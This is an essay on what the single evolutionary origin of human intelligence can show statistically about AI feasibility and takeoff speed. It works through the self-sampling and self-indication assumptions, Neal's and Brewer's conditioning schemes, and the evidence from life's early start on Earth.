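# Statistical inference from the single origin of general intelligence

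## The single case and the questions put to it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in almost any domain, including domains the learner's ancestors never encountered. People can learn chess, organic chemistry or tax law, even though natural selection didn't prepare them for any of these. As far as anyone knows, evolution has produced this ability only once, in the human lineage.

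Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on the origin of human intelligence for half a century, because for most of that time they had no other example of general intelligence. They have used it to argue that machines can match human intelligence, that building such machines will not be extremely hard, and that the machines may then pass the human level very quickly. Whether one event can support these conclusions is a problem of statistical inference, and an unusual one because everyone who studies the event exists as a result of it.

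### What happened, and when

Earth is 4.54 billion years old, with an uncertainty of less than 1 percent. Plate tectonics has destroyed the planet's first rocks, so geologists calculate its age from lead isotopes in iron meteorites and Earth's oldest lead ores (US Geological Survey, *Age of the Earth*). *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, based on nearly complete genomes of six ape species.

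The separate human line has existed for about 1/750 of Earth's history. Our own species, *Homo sapiens*, is 300,000 years old and has existed for about 1/15,000 of it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, gives the same age for general intelligence, which is correct only if the ability arose with the species. Science in anything like its present form is a few centuries old.

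No other lineage has built science or advanced technology, though several have come part of the way. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a detailed study of what AI forecasters can learn from human evolution, describe a crow that bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food, octopuses that use tools, and elephants whose abilities seem comparable to those of the great apes. They also note that humans drove the other hominids extinct and became the dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach this level usually prevents others from doing so, its descendants will find no equals, even on a planet where a second such species would otherwise have appeared before long. The absence of a second case is therefore weak evidence that the first was hard to produce.

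### Why forecasters turn to it

The case was first used to argue that AI is possible. In the 1970s, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and he argued that animals with brains show the same for intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument more formally. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. He concluded that they probably can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reports that this is still a common argument for the feasibility of human-level AI.

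A newer use of the single case concerns speed. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, opens *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with a short version of the argument. The human line split from the chimpanzees' a few million years ago, and in that short time its abilities grew far faster than earlier evolution would have suggested, so AI progress may at some point speed up in the same way. Assessing that inference requires two terms that people often treat as one.

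*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) offers usable markers for the two ends of that period: a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also starts takeoff at human level. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. On his definition, which Matthew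 Barnett sets out in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if it does not.

The choice of clock matters particularly for the human case. The record of human evolution stops at the human level, so anyone who assumes the same pace above that level is extrapolating beyond the data.

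A *discontinuity* is a jump well above the past trend on the same measure. The research group AI Impacts measures such jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

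AI takeoff can be fast without any discontinuity. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 15 percent chance that takeoff, as he measures it, takes less than a year even if AI progress stays continuous, because that progress may still be rapid. So showing that human intelligence arrived without a jump would not show that AI takeoff will be slow.

### Probability, abruptness, possibility

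Arguments from human origins address at least three different questions: how probable the origin of general intelligence was on a planet like Earth, how abrupt it was, and what it proves is possible. Much of the confusion about these arguments comes from switching between the questions.

The easiest question is whether matter can produce general intelligence at all, because one instance is enough to prove that it can. Humans are such an instance. They run on fewer than 10¹¹ neurons, and a process without foresight built them in under 4.6 billion years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* draws two further possibilities from the same instance. If an ideal general intelligence would be much smarter than a person, then people show that much weaker versions still work. People also show that a lineage can reach the human level without then quickly surpassing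 it. The usual explanation for that pause is the brain's hardware. The analogy with machines is weakest here because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, engineers can copy a digital system exactly, run it faster or move it to a bigger computer.

An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not how much work it takes or when it will be done. The existence of birds, for example, didn't show when the first aeroplane would fly. Shulman and Bostrom made a rough estimate of the computation needed for one method of producing intelligence, which is to rerun evolution inside a computer. They supposed some 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time and a billion years of evolution, and calculated that a machine would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate it all in a year. The fastest supercomputer at the time they wrote managed 10¹⁶, and they judged that even a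 century of hardware progress at the familiar rate would not close the gap. Engineers could surely skip a great deal of the process, since most of it had to do with things other than intelligence, but the saving might be 5 orders of magnitude or 25, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for choosing. Engineers might also use a method that doesn't follow evolution at all.

Probability is a different matter. To ask how probable general intelligence was is to ask how often it would appear if one could run many planets like Earth from the start. Shulman and Bostrom set two hypotheses side by side. Under *Non-hard Intelligence*, most planets with life go on to develop human-level intelligence. Under *Hard Intelligence*, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does, and Earth was extraordinarily lucky. They then show how much of the optimistic case rests on the choice between the two, by writing out the premises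 that Chalmers's short version leaves implicit:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then it was "non-hard" for evolution to do so.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Nobody in this debate disputes the opening premise, which is about what is possible. The next premise is about what is probable, and no argument is given for the step from one to the other. The same reasoning would lead a lottery winner to conclude that winning is not hard.

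How abruptly general intelligence arises is also a separate question from how probable it is, although Shulman and Bostrom's definitions tie the two together. Their Non-hard hypothesis includes a smooth path of small improvements from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and their Hard hypothesis includes the absence of one. But the path might be smooth even if hardly any planet's environments reward a species for climbing it, or it might have a sharp threshold that clever animals cross nearly everywhere. A forecaster interested in takeoff needs to know the shape of the path, which can't be inferred from an estimate of how many planets produce general intelligence.

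Abruptness also needs a measure. The most natural one, the number of species with general intelligence, is useless because the years-of-progress method treats any rise from zero to one as an infinite jump, and the first appearance of anything is such a rise. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the day the factory made its first one, the number of such scooters in the world rose by more than in all previous history. The group rightly excludes such cases and looks for breaks in a trend that was already under way. For human origins, that means choosing a graded ability that apes and earlier hominids also had, and the answer may well change with the choice. Two candidates are a lone human's ability to solve problems and the achievements of whole societies with language, and the size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may differ between the two.

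### How much one observation can show

It is tempting to say that one case is a sample of one and therefore proves next to nothing. That is wrong as a general rule, and Bayes' rule shows why. In its odds form the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a person gives one hypothesis over another before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

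Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that general intelligence typically arrives by a jump or gradually, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. She then considers the quick rise of the human line. She thinks a record like that had a 90 percent chance of occurring if jumps are typical and a 30 percent chance if gradual arrival is typical. (The numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so her posterior odds are 3 to 1. Her probability that jumps are typical therefore rises from 50 percent to 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent.

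A second person starts from the same even odds and accepts every date in the fossil and genetic record. He suspects that evolution began to favour general intelligence only late, in which case even a gradual process would look sudden against the whole history of life. He therefore gives the record a 90 percent chance whether or not gradual arrival is the norm. The likelihood ratio is 1, so he stays at 50 percent. The two people have the same evidence and the same prior, and disagree only about how probable such a record would be if gradual arrival were the norm. Most of the serious dispute about apes and humans is about that probability.

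The rule depends on how much more probable one hypothesis makes the observation than another, not on sample size, and a single observation can favor one hypothesis by a very large ratio. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, which bats use to find prey by sound. Someone might give equal odds to two hypotheses about planets with observers like us: either 1 percent of them have animals that echolocate, or all of them do. Finding bats on Earth is 100 times more probable under the second hypothesis, so the odds become 100 to 1 in its favor, or about 99 percent, from one planet. The inference works because our existence doesn't depend on bats, and a planet could easily have had observers without echolocation.

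An existence proof is the limiting case of the same calculation. The hypothesis that general intelligence cannot evolve gives the existence of humans a probability of zero, so the likelihood ratio against it is infinite. Even someone who started out 99.9 percent sure of the hypothesis would have to reject it.

The same observation may not help us choose between a different pair of hypotheses. Suppose that general intelligence evolves either on one Earth-like planet in 10 or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If someone picked a planet at random and found general intelligence on it, the likelihood ratio would be 10⁹⁹⁹ in favour of the first hypothesis, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. But nobody picked Earth at random. Anyone who asks the question must be on a planet where general intelligence evolved, which is an example of what philosophers call an observation selection effect. On this reasoning,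 the observation was certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the existence of humans is no evidence about how rare they are.

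## Why every observer finds that intelligence arose

The step from "evolution produced intelligence" to "it wasn't hard" is part of the four-premise argument above, which Shulman and Bostrom call the *argument from problem difficulty*. This argument uses evolution only to judge how hard the problem is and leaves open how engineers will solve it.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the opening premise, that evolution produced human intelligence, and grant the last, that engineers will probably solve a problem that isn't extremely difficult. They are more wary of the premise that a problem that wasn't hard for evolution isn't extremely difficult for engineers. This premise has some support. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman points out that people mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are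 hard to evolve. Natural selection works on random mutations close to designs that already exist, while people can plan and use theory. If planning always gives a large advantage, the difficulty of a problem for evolution is an upper limit on its difficulty for engineers. But evolution had far larger populations and far more time, so the advantage may vary from problem to problem. Confidence in engineers also needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Anyone with enough of that confidence doesn't need the argument, because engineers that good would also solve problems that were extremely difficult for evolution.

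That leaves the main claim Shulman and Bostrom challenge, that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. This claim also supports the plan to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second was for a single planet. If only one planet in a vast number produces intelligence, programmers would have to simulate a vast number of planets to be reasonably sure of getting it.

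### Why both scenarios predict the same observation

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) introduces selection effects with the example of a telephone pollster, who learns nothing about the opinions of people without telephones. An observation selection effect is more drastic because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

In a universe with 10¹⁰⁰³ living planets, Non-hard Intelligence implies that scientists evolve on most of those planets and learn from fossils that evolution produced them. Under Hard Intelligence, with its odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, scientists evolve on about a thousand planets, and nobody is on the others to observe that intelligence didn't evolve there. Either way, every scientist finds that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, so they can't use that finding to work out which kind of universe they live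 in.

Nobody can find that their own planet lacks intelligence, although people could have found that theirs had no echolocating bats. The same is true of everything that human intelligence required. The origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems and even the layout of the Solar System may each have taken extraordinary luck, and people would still find all of them in their past.

On this reasoning, one's own existence is no evidence about how easily observers arise. Philosophers disagree about whether this is right, and most of the disagreement is about which of two rules to follow.

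### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the rules with a story called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. They all know the set-up, but they can't see or talk to one another. One person then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. What probability should she assign to heads?

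Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), she should reason as if she were drawn at random from the actual observers in some set, called her *reference class*. Here the class is everyone God created. Before she learns her room number, she has no reason to favour either result, so the probability of heads is 1/2. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, her chance of being in one of them was 10/1,000. Finding herself there is therefore 100 times more probable under heads, which raises her probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 percent.

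The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) is the rule that one's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. As in Shulman and Bostrom's paper, the name here refers to that rule used together with SSA. To apply it, she multiplies the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in her situation if it were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Before she learns her room number, there are a thousand people in her situation if the coin landed tails and ten if it landed heads, so heads has a probability of 1/101. Once she learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms, there are ten people in her situation under either result, and the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

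The two rules give very different results when applied to evolution. If someone follows SSA and takes "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, every member of the class lives on a planet where intelligence arose, under both Hard and Non-hard Intelligence. The likelihood ratio for finding that intelligence arose on her own planet is therefore 1. To distinguish the two hypotheses, she must use facts that could have been different, such as the timing of evolutionary steps and the abilities that evolved outside the human line.

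A follower of SIA weights each hypothesis by how many observers like us it implies. Non-hard Intelligence implies about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with such observers as Hard Intelligence does, so she multiplies its odds by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Hardly any other evidence could outweigh a factor that large. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the biological evidence favours Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, and a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve.

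SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers see what we see, so it doesn't always favour easier evolution. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet. If it usually arose quickly, there would be more civilisations but perhaps fewer that arrived as late as ours. We also see no aliens. If civilisations were common and tended to spread, one of them might have colonised Earth before humans could evolve. SIA therefore favours explanations on which civilisations are common but don't reach each other, for instance because interstellar travel is impossible. Shulman and Bostrom think that such explanations would end up the most probable even if their initial probability were only 0.1 percent. They conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system, but leaves practically no chance for Hard Intelligence.

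A supporter of the evolutionary argument could accept this result and move on to the question about engineers. But the result depends on almost no biology. Shulman calls it "almost an a priori argument", and many people distrust SIA mainly for that reason.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment that Bostrom and Ćirković used in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, their 2003 reply to Ken Olum, a defender of the rule. In it, physicists in 2100 have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates that they find equally plausible. One theory implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. A simple experiment will decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because by SIA the theory with more observers is already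 about a trillion times more likely to be true. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this as close to a proof that SIA is absurd.

Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally probable, but he doubts that they should. He compares them to the promises of a stranger who asks for a dollar and offers ten tomorrow. Most people refuse, and they also refuse if he promises ten million. So they must think the probability that he will pay falls at least in proportion to the sum he promises. Olum suggests that perhaps a theory should likewise lose probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage the larger universe gets from SIA.

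Bostrom and Ćirković find the analogy weak. Scientists who prefer simple theories want fewer independent assumptions, not less matter, and cosmologists readily accept enormous universes. Bostrom and Ćirković also change the thought experiment so that a penalty on size can't help. In their version, both theories describe universes of the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers per unit of space. The physicists run an experiment that has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, and the result favours the theory with fewer observers. The philosopher had given that theory odds of one in a trillion. The result raises the odds by a factor of a million, to one in a million, so he still bets against it.

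This second version is the one that matters for evolution, because Hard and Non-hard Intelligence differ only in how often planets produce observers, not in how big the universe is. SIA is also easier to defend in this version. Neal defends its verdict by imagining that a dozen or so beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star. They want to know whether planets like Earth can form throughout the galaxy or only near 1 percent of its stars. The beings in our sun then notice people on Earth. For them this is ordinary evidence, 100 times more probable if such planets can form everywhere, and they should shift their odds by that factor. Once we have talked to them, we and they have the same information. But if we both follow SSA and each count only our own kind, we stay at even odds while they go to 100 to 1, which seems strange given that shared information.

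A follower of SSA can avoid the disagreement by putting people and star-beings in the same reference class. But then, before they look at any planets, the star-beings must give odds of 100 to 1 that such planets are rare, because they would be less likely to find themselves star-beings if planet-dwellers were common. Neal finds this no more plausible than what the philosopher says. His companion examples show that SSA also has presumptuous consequences, though they don't refute it.

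*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, extends this counterargument to the *doomsday argument*, in which people apply SSA to their place in human history. Under SSA, being among the first hundred billion humans is more probable if few more will ever live, so anyone who finds herself that early should raise her estimate of the probability of early extinction. The reasoning is the same as in God's Coin Toss, with an early birth in place of a low room number. SIA cancels this increase, and the paper argues that no alternative assumption can.

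One of the paper's examples, taken from Bostrom, is a lazy Adam. He and Eve are the only people, and if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If they went on to have billions of descendants, it would be extremely improbable for them to be among the first two humans, so under SSA they should confidently expect the deer. Bostrom has defended such results by arguing that sound probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in very unusual positions. The paper replies that Adam's confidence would be unjustified even if he turned out to be right. It also argues that a narrower reference class would not help, since being early would still be more probable if fewer people ever lived.

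The companions favor SIA over SSA on how often planets produce observers, but a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is still hard to believe. The coin toss shows why both views lead to extreme results. If God makes a trillion trillion people on tails instead of a thousand, a follower of SIA is almost certain of tails before she learns her room number, while a follower of SSA is almost certain of heads after she learns it.

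### Conditioning on everything one remembers

Neal proposes dropping both rules. When SIA and SSA are used together, the choice of reference class has no effect on the answer. A larger class gains probability from having more members and loses the same amount because each member is a smaller part of it. Neal suspects that a simpler principle explains this, which he calls *Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (FNC). Under FNC, a person should take into account everything she remembers, down to the name of her kindergarten teacher, but only as the fact that someone with those memories exists. She should leave out the "indexical" fact that she is that person.

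In his example, an experiment has an unknown number of subjects, with every number from 1 to 20 equally likely beforehand. A woman finds that she is one of them. Each subject has some tiny probability ε of having exactly her memories, so with *n* subjects the probability that someone has them is very nearly *n*ε. Twenty subjects are therefore 20 times as probable as one. The numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, so the probability of 20 subjects rises from 5 percent to 20/210, or 9.5 percent, and the probability of a single subject falls to 0.5 percent. SIA gives the same answers, but FNC doesn't need a reference class.

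FNC also leads to presumptuous conclusions. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a prisoner who has spent her whole life in a cell and knows no astronomy. She is unsure how often life arises at suitable sites, such as habitable planets, and how often life leads to conscious observers. For each rate, she gives equal probability to every factor of ten. The chance that someone like her exists is proportional to both rates, so FNC requires her to weight her probabilities by both. From her existence alone, she becomes 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites.

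Neal argues that the effect is weaker in practice, since civilisations can interfere with each other. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, a species could spread through most of the galaxy in around 10 million years. If civilisations arise too easily, one of them will probably have settled Earth, or made itself known, before anyone with our memories could live here. In his model, the probability that such a person exists rises with the rate at which civilisations arise until we should expect about one other civilisation to have interfered, and falls after that. This stops FNC from favouring ever higher rates, but FNC still counts against very low ones, so someone who uses it will reject Hard Intelligence about as firmly as someone who uses SIA.

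FNC also fails in an infinite universe, where someone with any given set of memories is certain to exist whatever else is true. It therefore gives no way to learn from any evidence, including laboratory experiments. Neal advises ignoring infinity for now. He estimates that a brain could hold something like 2 to the power of 10¹¹ different sets of memories, while the observable universe has room for at most about 10⁴² observers, so duplicate sets of memories are not a practical worry.

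The post *Anthropics* argues that FNC is inconsistent over time. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain one copy of a woman or a thousand identical copies. While the copies are identical, someone with her memories certainly exists in either case, so the odds stay even. Once the copies begin to have slightly different experiences, someone with her exact memories is about a thousand times more likely to exist if there are a thousand copies, so FNC requires her to shift her odds toward a thousand copies by that factor. She could have predicted this shift whatever she was going to experience, and a reasonable person who knows which way her estimate will move would move it now.

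### Adding the chance of being selected

Neal briefly considered *Full Indexical Conditioning* (FIC), in which the person also uses the fact that she is the one with these memories. He set it aside because it seemed to him to require that each person have a mysterious "essence" beyond her memories. Brewer and colleagues revived the idea without the essences. They imagine a computer program that simulates a universe. If no observers arise in the simulation, the program reports that there are none. If some do, it picks one at random and prints that observer's details. The evidence is the printout, and its probability has two parts:

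P(Alice exists and is selected) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists)

FNC consists of only the existence part. The selection part resembles SSA. In God's Coin Toss, there are ten people in the first ten rooms whichever way the coin lands, so the probability that one of them has a particular set of memories is 10ε under both results. The chance that the program picks that person is 1/10 under heads and 1/1,000 under tails. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101, as it is under SSA.

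Applying FIC to the universe removes nearly all the evidence that Alice's existence provides under FNC. Suppose *M* observers exist. The probability that one of them is Alice is *M*ε, and the probability that she is the one selected is 1/*M*. The product is ε whenever *M* is at least 1. So only the probability that at least one observer exists matters. If there are *N* suitable sites, and each produces observers with probability *r*, that probability is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. It is close to 1 when *r* is well above 1/*N*, and falls towards zero when *r* is well below it.

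Neal roughly estimates that the observable universe has 10²² stars. The table below shows the evidence if each star counts as one suitable site. The last column ignores interference between civilisations.

| Chance that a site produces observers | Expected number of sites with observers | Probability that any observers exist (FIC) | Weight relative to 1 in 10 (SIA or FNC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10²¹ | 1 | 1 |
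| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10⁷ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻²³ |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁹⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁹⁹⁹ |

Under Hard Intelligence, how likely our existence was depends on the size of the universe. If the universe has only 10²² sites, a rate of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would almost surely have produced no observers, so our existence is overwhelming evidence against that rate. The rate remains plausible only if the universe has roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sites or more, and in an infinite universe our existence rules out no rate above zero. This does little to help the evolutionary argument, because our existence fits a rate of one in 10¹⁵ as well as a rate of one in 10, and intelligence would clearly be hard at one in 10¹⁵. Under FIC, the choice between those two rates depends on other evidence and on the prior.

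### Whether the reference class still matters

FIC brings back the reference class, since the program has to pick its observer from some set. Neal thinks the need for a reference class is enough on its own to reject SSA. He argues that the number of humans who will ever live is a matter of fact and shouldn't depend on whether we count earlier species of *Homo*, or descendants with computers in their brains, as being like us. Brewer and colleagues respond that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question and we write the unknowns as proportions.

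They explain this by giving Alice a birthplace, Wales, and having her wonder how its population compares with that of the United States. She has read about both countries but never learned how many people live there. Let the reference class be everyone in the two countries. The probability that she exists is proportional to the population of Wales, and the probability that she is selected is one over the combined population. Multiplied together, they give the Welsh share of the total. If she thought every share equally likely to begin with, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. (She is wrong, of course, but most people in the two countries who reasoned this way would be led in the right direction.)

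If the class is instead everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the evidence becomes the Welsh share of that larger population. This equals the Welsh share of Wales and the United States combined, multiplied by the share of the larger population that lives in those two countries. The original share is still a factor in this product, so Alice can draw the same conclusion about it.

This works if her beliefs about the two factors are independent. Brewer and colleagues show in an appendix that if they aren't, the second factor also affects what she should conclude about the first. They acknowledge that dependence between unknowns is normal when people apply FIC. It matters a great deal in God's Coin Toss. Suppose 99,000 other people live elsewhere however the coin lands, and the reference class now includes them. The woman in one of the first ten rooms is one of 99,010 people if the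 coin landed heads and one of 100,000 if it landed tails. Those numbers are nearly the same, so her probability of heads drops from 99 percent to just over 50 percent.

Writing the unknowns as proportions doesn't prevent this. The first ten rooms hold everyone in the numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a hundredth of them if it lands tails. But the share of all people who are in numbered rooms is about 99 times larger under tails, which almost cancels the difference. The same toss determines both proportions, so she can't treat them as independent.

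Brewer and colleagues make an exception for classes that are too small. If Alice wants to know what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh, her class must include at least the whole United Kingdom. If she includes only herself, she is certain to be selected, FIC turns back into FNC, and the presumptuous conclusions return. In the original coin toss, a class limited to the first ten rooms gives heads a probability of 1/2 instead of 100/101. The exception is sound, but it doesn't cover errors caused by a large class, as in the coin toss with 99,000 extra people.

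The question of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve has the same structure. Brewer and colleagues define conscious observers only vaguely and think that changing the class is unlikely to alter their result. They also insist that a reference class need not involve consciousness, and that one could reason the same way about rocks. Their method therefore allows a reference class of all animals.

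Suppose a million planets each have a trillion animals over their history, and general intelligence arises on either one planet in 10 or one in 10,000. Each planet where it arises has a billion people. If the reference class contains only people, some are practically certain to exist at either rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If it contains every animal, we are a random draw from about 10¹⁸ creatures at either rate, of which 10¹⁴ are people at the higher rate and 10¹¹ at the lower. The draw is then 1,000 times more likely to be a person at the higher rate, so our existence is strong evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. There is a case for leaving out crows and octopuses, since they can't ask how they came to exist. But that is a judgement about who belongs in the sample, and the claim that our existence is almost no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve depends on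 it.

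## How far the answer depends on the prior

If our existence is little evidence about how often general intelligence evolves, an estimate has to rest on a prior and on facts about Earth that could have been different. With only one planet to study, the prior can easily affect the estimate more than those facts do, so two people who both believe they have assumed nothing may reach opposite conclusions.

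### One success in one trial

Setting selection aside for now, suppose someone picks an Earth-like planet at random and finds general intelligence on it. Let *p* be the probability that such a planet produces general intelligence. A *uniform prior* treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The finding has probability *p*, so it makes a value of 0.8 twice as probable as 0.4. The average value of *p* rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that *p* is above 1/2 rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

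The figure of 2/3 is a case of the *rule of succession*, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule puts the probability of success on the next trial at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the proportion of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so when there has been only one real trial, two of the three trials behind the answer are imaginary.

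A *log-uniform prior* gives equal probability to each factor of ten. It needs a lower limit, because there is no end to the factors of ten below 1. If the limit is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the rate under Hard Intelligence, the probability that *p* is above one half starts at only 0.03 percent. It rises to 50 percent if a randomly chosen planet turns out to have general intelligence. A single random case would therefore bring people with these two priors fairly close together, at 75 and 50 percent.

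For Earth, though, a selection effect may cancel the update, as it does for followers of SSA who count only intelligent beings. One person then stays at 50 percent and the other at 0.03 percent, and they disagree only because they started with different priors.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects this step for abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living chemistry. He calls life on Earth "old evidence", a fact we already knew, and points out that scientists rightly use such facts, such as Mercury's odd orbit, which astronomers knew about before Einstein explained it. He concludes that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, when Earth was one lifeless planet among many. Whitmire argues that abiogenesis typically takes either much less time than a planet stays habitable or much more, since the two times depend on different physics. Life on Earth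 was almost certain if abiogenesis takes much less time, and he puts the probability below 1/10 if it takes much more. The likelihood ratio is then above 10, so someone who started at even odds should be more than 91 percent sure that abiogenesis is fast.

The problem with this evidence is that nobody could have found themselves on a planet where life never began, not that the evidence is old. By contrast, the person in one of Whitmire's examples who draws marble number 7 from an urn could have drawn a different marble. We single out the early Earth from all the other lifeless planets only because we know what happened on it later. Whitmire's calculation weights each hypothesis by how often planets like Earth would produce life if it were true, much as SIA does, so people who distrust SIA have the same reason to distrust his result.

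### The evidence of an early start

Most work on estimating a rate from one case is about abiogenesis, because life could have begun much later than it did, even though it had to begin on our planet for us to be here.

Lineweaver and Davis, in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common …?* (2002), explain the idea with a daily lottery in which the chance of winning on any day, *q*, is unknown. Someone gathers gamblers who won at least once in the first 12 days, picks one at random, and learns that he won within the first three. Early wins are more common among winners if the lottery is easy to win, so *q* is probably not tiny. Lineweaver and Davis calculate with 95 percent confidence that *q* is above 12 percent. Their group contains only winners because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life had begun.

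For Earth, they estimated that life took at most about 600 million years to appear once huge impacts had stopped sterilising the planet. They concluded, again with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of life arising is above 13 percent on similar planets older than about a billion years. They added that this doesn't necessarily make life common, since such planets may be rare.

One of their own examples shows how little the early date contributes. Suppose that 30 percent of planets like Earth develop life within the first 600 million years in which it is possible. Of all the planets that have life by Earth's present age, 32 percent will then have got it that early. If the figure is 3 percent instead of 30, the share is 14 percent. So when *q* falls by a factor of 10, the probability of what we observe falls by a factor of only 2.3. Reducing *q* further makes hardly any difference,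 because a single event that could have happened at any time in 4.566 billion years still has a 13 percent chance of falling in the first 600 million. (The match with their lower limit is a coincidence.)

Brewer (2008) showed in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that Lineweaver and Davis's confidence came mainly from their prior. They had in effect used a uniform prior on *q*, which makes the range from 49 to 51 percent as probable as the range from 0 to 2 percent and gives almost no weight to values like one in a million. Before any evidence, this prior already implies with 95 percent confidence that *q* is above 5 percent, and the early date of life's origin only raised that limit to 13 percent.

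### Working through the likelihood

Brewer's model has a constant rate, λ, at which life arises on a lifeless planet, measured here in origins per billion years. The probability density for a first origin at time *t*ₐ is λ exp(−λ*t*ₐ). Since we couldn't be here unless life had begun by now, he divides this by the probability that it does, which is 1 − exp(−λ*t*ₙₒw). This gives the likelihood:

L(λ) = λ exp(−λ*t*ₐ) / (1 − exp(−λ*t*ₙₒw))

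Brewer and colleagues use 0.5 billion years for *t*ₐ and 4.5 billion for *t*ₙₒw. The likelihood is then highest at a rate of about 2 per billion years, which would make the average wait equal to the half billion years we observe:

L(2) = 2 × exp(−1) / (1 − exp(−9)) = 0.736

As the rate approaches zero, the likelihood approaches 1/4.5, or 0.222, because a very unlikely event is equally likely to happen at any time, given that it does happen. The likelihood at the best-fitting rate, 0.736, is therefore only about 3.3 times the likelihood at a vanishingly small rate. With the dates Brewer chose in 2008, 0.25 and 4.3 billion years, the ratio is 6.3, which is still modest.

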